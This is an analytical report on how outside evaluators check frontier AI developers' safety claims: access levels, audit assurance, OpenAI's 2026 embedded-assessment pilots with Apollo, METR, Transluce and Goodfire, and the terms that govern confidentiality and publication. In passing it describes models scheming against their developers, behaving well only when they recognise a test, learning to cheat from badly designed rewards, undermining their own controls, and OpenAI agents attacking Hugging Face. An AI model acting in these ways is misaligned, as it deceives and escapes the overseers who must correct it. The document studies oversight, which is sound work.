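The February figure is some evidence against an error this large. If the same rating model had wrongly promoted 15 percent of the work in February, the index could not have been below 1 percent. But the error rate may have grown since. Claude is easier to mistake for the leader when it does most of the work under close direction than when a person does most of the work. If more of the August work was closely directed in this way, the rating model had more chances to make this mistake.

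Anthropic plans to publish the index regularly, so it could register its method in advance. Before the next period begins, it could fix the instructions, the rating model and the sampling rule, and publish a hash of any part it wants to keep secret. When it replaces the rating model, it could have the old and new versions rate the same records, so that readers can separate changes in the work from changes caused by the new model. Hashes of the sampled records would let an evaluator who gains access later confirm that the records are the same. A zero-knowledge proof that a model of Claude's size produced the ratings would require far too much computation with the methods of 2024, and would leave the meaning of AL4 just as uncertain.

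In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier evidence on the subject, in the research section of its February risk report, and found that it did not adequately support the section's conclusion. The evidence came partly from a staff survey, which METR criticised for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also had a significant objection to how Anthropic presented the evidence. An index based on work records avoids some of a survey's problems, but readers again see only a summary of the evidence.

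*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that evidence on how far AI is automating its own development depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Companies also have reasons to withhold the records that would settle the question. In November 2026, METR published a separate review of Anthropic's internal data. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's many redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

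## Access for outside evaluators and their independence

Anthropic could let an outside evaluator run its natural language autoencoder (NLA) on Claude. The evaluator could choose the transcripts, confirm that the right version of the model was running, and count the false alarms. Everyone else would then have a second account of the tool's accuracy, but couldn't check that one either. Its value would depend on what Anthropic let the evaluator do and how freely the evaluator could report on the work.

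### What each level of access allows

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not specify what that means in practice. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, AL1 to AL3. These are unrelated to Epoch AI's similarly named scale of automation.

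At AL1, the evaluator has black-box access and can send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes together with its private reasoning. AL2, or grey-box access, adds some of the model's internals. AL3, or white-box access, covers the whole model. The evaluator can train the model further and has access to its gradients, which are the rates of change that go into a Jacobian lens (J-lens). Charnock and colleagues define the levels, and the checks in the last column follow from how the instruments work.

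| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Checks on a new instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Answers, sometimes reasoning | Minimal | Rerun a test that scores text; search the reasoning for suspicion of a test |
| AL2 | Also some internals, such as activations and token probabilities | Substantial | Apply a finished NLA or J-lens to new transcripts |
| AL3 | Also gradients and further training | Comprehensive | Build a separate NLA or J-lens; plant a fault and see whether the tool finds it |

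Charnock and colleagues think AL1 might be enough for a minor update and AL2 for a model with much greater capabilities. They would reserve AL3 for cases such as a step change in capabilities or a release that depends on the evaluation. A new evaluation tool can need more access than the model's risk alone would suggest. For example, an outsider cannot train an NLA for Claude without white-box access, because both halves of the tool start as copies of Claude.

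Rerunning the developer's own tool requires less access. The evaluator could submit transcripts to Anthropic's computers and receive the NLA's explanations without seeing any weights or activations. That would let the evaluator measure the tool's false alarm rate, though they would have to trust that the explanations came from the right model.

The evaluator also needs to know the grading model's instructions, the rule for choosing tokens and which layer the tool reads. Charnock and colleagues distinguish such information from access to the model. That makes sense, because an evaluator with all of Claude's weights but none of these details could only guess at Anthropic's procedure.

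Evaluators often have too little time as well. Charnock and colleagues found that access before release ranges from none to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An NLA takes a long time to train even for a small model, so a week might be enough to rerun a finished tool on a frontier model but probably not to rebuild the tool. To repeat a disputed run later, evaluators also need access to the same model version after the developer has replaced it.

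### How much an audit takes on trust

Even an evaluator with white-box access may have to assume that the developer supplied the same model that customers use. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, classify audits by how many such assumptions the auditor makes. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- **AAL-1** corresponds to the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system.
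- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. The auditor also looks at risks across the company.
- **AAL-3** leaves fewer assumptions untested and covers the relevant systems and processes more fully.
- **AAL-4** allows the auditor to rule out significant deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They consider the two highest levels technically and organisationally infeasible for now.

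An AAL-1 audit could confirm that Anthropic's tool gives the published readings on the system Anthropic supplied. An AAL-4 audit could also rule out the possibility that Anthropic supplied a different system or hid unfavourable runs. Neither would show that a reading of suspicion reflects what Claude believes, although Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to examine whether tests measure what they should.

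The proposal also says that every audit should state the conditions under which its findings hold, and that the findings should lapse when those conditions change. For instance, an audit of an NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 should lapse when Anthropic trains a new NLA for the next model. Several contributors to the proposal work for Apollo, METR or Transluce, which carry out outside assessments and would gain from more demand for them.

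### Confirming a test or applying another

Evaluators can check how a developer ran its test or investigate the same claim with their own test. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) calls the first a methodology review and the second an independent evaluation.

OpenAI used a methodology review for gpt-oss, its open-weight model. To find out whether criminals could make the model dangerous by training it further, OpenAI trained harmful versions itself and measured what they could do. It chose a review because few organisations outside the big developers could have repeated this experiment. Over several weeks, outside reviewers examined the method and transcripts of the runs. OpenAI changed its final procedure in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

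The same reasoning applies to NLAs for the largest models. Reviewers can find a leading prompt, a missing control or a bad grading rule, but they may miss problems elsewhere if they see only the runs the developer shows them. An independent evaluation, like any test that uses a different instrument, is better at exposing errors built into the developer's own instrument.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, expects that outsiders can validate important safety claims and that their different methods may reveal problems the developer missed. For a new tool, a review will often be the only option at first, because nobody has yet built a comparable one.

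### Apollo's case for going inside

Developers often cannot publish the evidence that would support their safety claims. To show that training did not teach a model to deceive, for example, a company might have to reveal its training data and how it rewards answers. Apollo Research argues that an independent group could inspect this material and publish only its conclusion.

Apollo also argues that outsiders can contribute expertise. It concedes that developers understand their own training runs better than an outsider could, but says that detecting scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, takes additional skills that have little to do with building products. One outside group could develop these skills and use them at several companies. Apollo acknowledges that this works only if outside assessment becomes normal, not if one cooperative developer allows it once.

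Apollo Research (2026) adds that a model that recognises tests may behave well in them and badly afterwards. Its answers would then no longer be good evidence, and evaluators would need to look inside the model. This is a strong reason to give them deeper access, but they would then depend on tools such as the NLA and the J-lens, whose error rates are uncertain.

Apollo has an interest in the outcome, since it does this kind of work. If it publishes only a conclusion, readers have to trust Apollo instead of the developer, because they cannot recalculate anything and may not be able to tell a careful investigation from a superficial one. The redactions in METR's November review of Anthropic's internal data caused the same problem.

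### Security, cost and capture

An evaluator with deep access learns things that a competitor or criminal would like to know. Charnock and colleagues give several examples. Someone who studies a model's safety filters also learns how to get around them, and token probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. Evaluators who work for several companies could also carry know-how from one to another without meaning to. This worry is reasonable, since the Glasgow physicists learned how to measure sapphire by watching a visitor work.

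Other industries have ways to limit these risks. A company can screen visitors, escort them, show them sensitive documents only in a review room and give them accounts that expire. It can also record which files they open. For remote work, the company can offer an interface that runs agreed calculations and returns only the results. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine security threats to remote evaluations and safeguards that could protect both sides. Sealed hardware could eventually serve the same purpose, although Charnock and colleagues note that it still requires everyone to be online at the same time.

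Evaluators have secrets to protect too, especially their test questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) uses the term "mutual privacy" for arrangements that protect both parties. Running an evaluation on the developer's premises and computers protects the developer well but may expose the evaluator's questions.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one developer said it would ask evaluators testing a model before release whether it could keep their records. Another offered to retain no data on request, but said this was not always technically possible before a model's release. This exception is awkward because a leak at this stage would let the developer adjust the model before anyone else could test it.

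Outside evaluations also take up staff time and can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies appoint one person to coordinate the work and use standard terms, so they don't have to negotiate every visit from scratch. These measures would save time, but someone who understands the company's systems would still have to help evaluators use them.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that evaluators' new access leads to useful results, which a visit alone doesn't guarantee. An investigation at OpenAI shows why the question matters. After OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR researchers and one from another non-profit investigated inside the company. They had six days on site, spread over three visits, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*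 (2026) in Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI.

The investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' reports often lacked key details or were wrong or overconfident. Although the investigators had real access, their findings therefore depended partly on another AI tool that made errors of its own.

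Keeping evaluators independent of the developer is harder than preventing leaks. An evaluator who needs the developer's permission to return has a reason to avoid offending it, even if nobody applies pressure. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) describe a related conflict of interest across the industry, where the companies that make and sell AI also help design and promote the evaluations, which then serve both as marketing and as evidence about whether governments should regulate.

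### The September pledges and the November agreements

Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that in September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Later that month, OpenAI published four areas for assessors to test and seven principles for their work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles include giving the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

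On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the work also supports its commitments under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

| Assessor | Task | Access and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, covering agreed claims, models and periods |
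| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests and monitors missed | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected tests |
| Goodfire | Analyse model internals to monitor and debug training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |

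Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. It matters to these assessors because a model can learn to cheat or deceive if its rewards are badly designed.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will receive relevant code and datasets, along with the available reasoning and rewards from training. Apollo can also question versions of the model saved during training. METR will set its own priorities within the agreed limits. OpenAI has provisionally agreed to a second METR assessment, which would cover the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

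But the pilots do not provide employee-level access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October, when METR said that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but concludes that they do not fulfil Altman's promise, and the assessors' own descriptions support his conclusion.

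*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Head Topics' repost of an NPR report, adds criticisms from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She says no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and only two assessors appear to have permission to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with them. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet.

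This restriction could matter when evaluators check a new tool. An employee may know that a team discarded several runs before the one it published, or that the tool works only at a carefully chosen layer. These facts may not appear in the official records, and the employee may not want to mention them if the company will be informed.

Transluce's pilot comes closest of the four to checking OpenAI's instruments. Transluce's staff will judge how well OpenAI's tests capture bad behaviour and can run some of their own tools and tests on the models. Goodfire's work on model internals could help show whether tools that read activations can be trusted. But OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for that work, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

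### The dispute over Apollo's scope

In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was not providing the access it had promised. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's reporting, Meinke accused OpenAI of treating part of one model's training as the entire scope of the assessment.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Chen said that assessors had access to the company's largest training run, its transcripts and monitors, and contact with staff, and that Apollo could request more. Neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what the limits on access were. Nightingale's researchers expect Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

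A narrow scope matters more for some findings than for others. A single clear case of a model undermining its controls would prove that this can happen, even if Apollo had looked at very little. But Apollo is also to assess the claim that training did not encourage such behaviour, and to support that claim it would have to look at most of the training.

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that training contains one fault of this kind, which is equally likely to be anywhere. Suppose also that Apollo always recognises the fault when it examines the right part. If Apollo examines a share f of the training and finds nothing, the remaining chance of a fault is:

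P = (1 − f) / (2 − f)

A clean search of a quarter of the training lowers the chance only from 50 to 43 percent, and a clean search of three quarters lowers it to 20 percent. Real searches also miss things, so these figures are too low. Readers of Apollo's final report will therefore need to know how much of the training Apollo examined as well as what it found.

### Who chooses the evaluator and who pays

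OpenAI chose the four organisations and has some control over which people they send. Each Transluce staff member needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. Some screening is reasonable for people who will see trade secrets, but a company could use it to keep out a capable critic. A body that neither side controls could do the screening instead.

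Brundage and colleagues want standard terms for all audits, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. They also propose a non-profit like the American body that oversees the auditors of public companies. It would supervise auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, which would give them a reason to worry about their reputation with someone other than the client.

OpenAI said in 2025 that it offered all outside assessors compensation, either by paying them directly or by covering costs such as the use of its models. Some decline it. OpenAI also says that payment never depends on the result. That removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results, but assessors may still worry that reporting unfavorable ones will hurt their chances of getting another contract.

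Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. This reduces Transluce's financial dependence on OpenAI, but it still relies on the company for access. Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 for a more complete assessment, but the two organisations have not finalised the details. Brundage and colleagues call for the disclosure of all financial relationships and for research into other ways to pay auditors.

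Conflicts of interest can arise even without fees. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If the report is right, Goodfire gave up a great deal to remain independent, but it also examines the models of a company that considered buying it. Conflicts can also arise when people move between evaluators and AI developers. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for moves in either direction, and OpenAI's protocols for the pilots contain a section on disclosing conflicts and on such periods.

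Apollo has a different kind of tie to OpenAI. The two have already worked together on several studies, including one that tested OpenAI's methods for preventing scheming, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo therefore knows the systems well, but it could also find it harder to criticise methods that it helped to study, though nothing in its public dispute with OpenAI suggests that it is too deferential.

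### Who controls the records

Unlike David Douglass, who had a copy of Weber's tape, an AI evaluator may have no copy of the material they examined. Infobae reports that Apollo's researchers work on OpenAI's equipment and that the two sides must keep a record of formal conversations. If the transcripts stay with OpenAI, a third group can recheck Apollo's analysis only with OpenAI's permission.

OpenAI's 2025 article includes excerpts from its contracts with assessors who test models before release. Under one contract, either the assessor keeps the right to use its own work for research or OpenAI licenses that right back to it, which suggests that OpenAI owned the work in some cases. The contract also defines both the work and the terms of the agreement as OpenAI's confidential information, so the assessor could not freely explain what restrictions it had worked under.

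In another excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. By then, the developer will probably have replaced the model, and customers will long since have decided whether to trust it.

The 2026 pilots are more open about the limits on assessors' work. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, a practice it calls meta-transparency. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Readers will then be able to tell whether the assessor found no problem or could not look for one.

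### Who may report a failed replication

An outside check protects the public only if the evaluator can publish an unwelcome result. Under the 2025 terms, assessors had to submit publications to OpenAI for written approval. OpenAI said it reviewed them for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Results counted as confidential if they came from an unreleased version of a model or from a model that was still unreleased on the planned publication date.

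The review for accuracy is a particular problem when a replication fails. The developer believes its original result, so it will suspect that the evaluator made a mistake, and it may be right. But if the developer also decides whether the evaluator can publish, it is judging a dispute it is part of. Weber also thought Richard Garwin was wrong, but both published their arguments, so other physicists could weigh them.

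Apollo's 2026 agreement with OpenAI reduces this danger. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. It can also withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but not because the information would make OpenAI look bad. Outsiders would find it hard to verify that OpenAI had kept to this limit, because almost any detail of a frontier model can count as intellectual property.

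Apollo plans two reports, one on training and one on the other questions. It cannot publish what OpenAI employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can see it in advance and request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report.

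Transluce also agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If its staff reran one of OpenAI's deception tests on such a model and found twice as much deception as OpenAI had, the committee would learn of the discrepancy but the public would not. Transluce could repeat the test on a released model and publish that result, but the two models might behave differently. An outside check can matter most for internal models, because nobody else can test them.

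Restrictions like this could distort the published record even if every report is accurate. If evaluators try to replicate ten results and succeed with six, their success rate is 60 percent. If they can publish all six successes but only two of the four failures, readers will see a rate of 75 percent. Registering the checks in advance would prevent this if evaluators later account for each one, even if only to say that they cannot publish the outcome.

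The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to assess the characteristics in question. Transluce will use the standard to document the conditions of its pilot. If other assessors did the same, readers could compare the terms that different developers impose. A developer can still refuse access that the standard calls for, but the refusal would be easier to see.

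The timing of publication also needs rules. Giving a company time to fix a security hole before disclosing it protects the company's customers, but a disputed measurement may involve nothing to fix, and during any delay readers see the original number without the challenge to it. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors in an audit but not influence its conclusions. For a failed replication, that could mean giving the developer a short, fixed period to comment, after which the evaluator publishes its result with the developer's reply.
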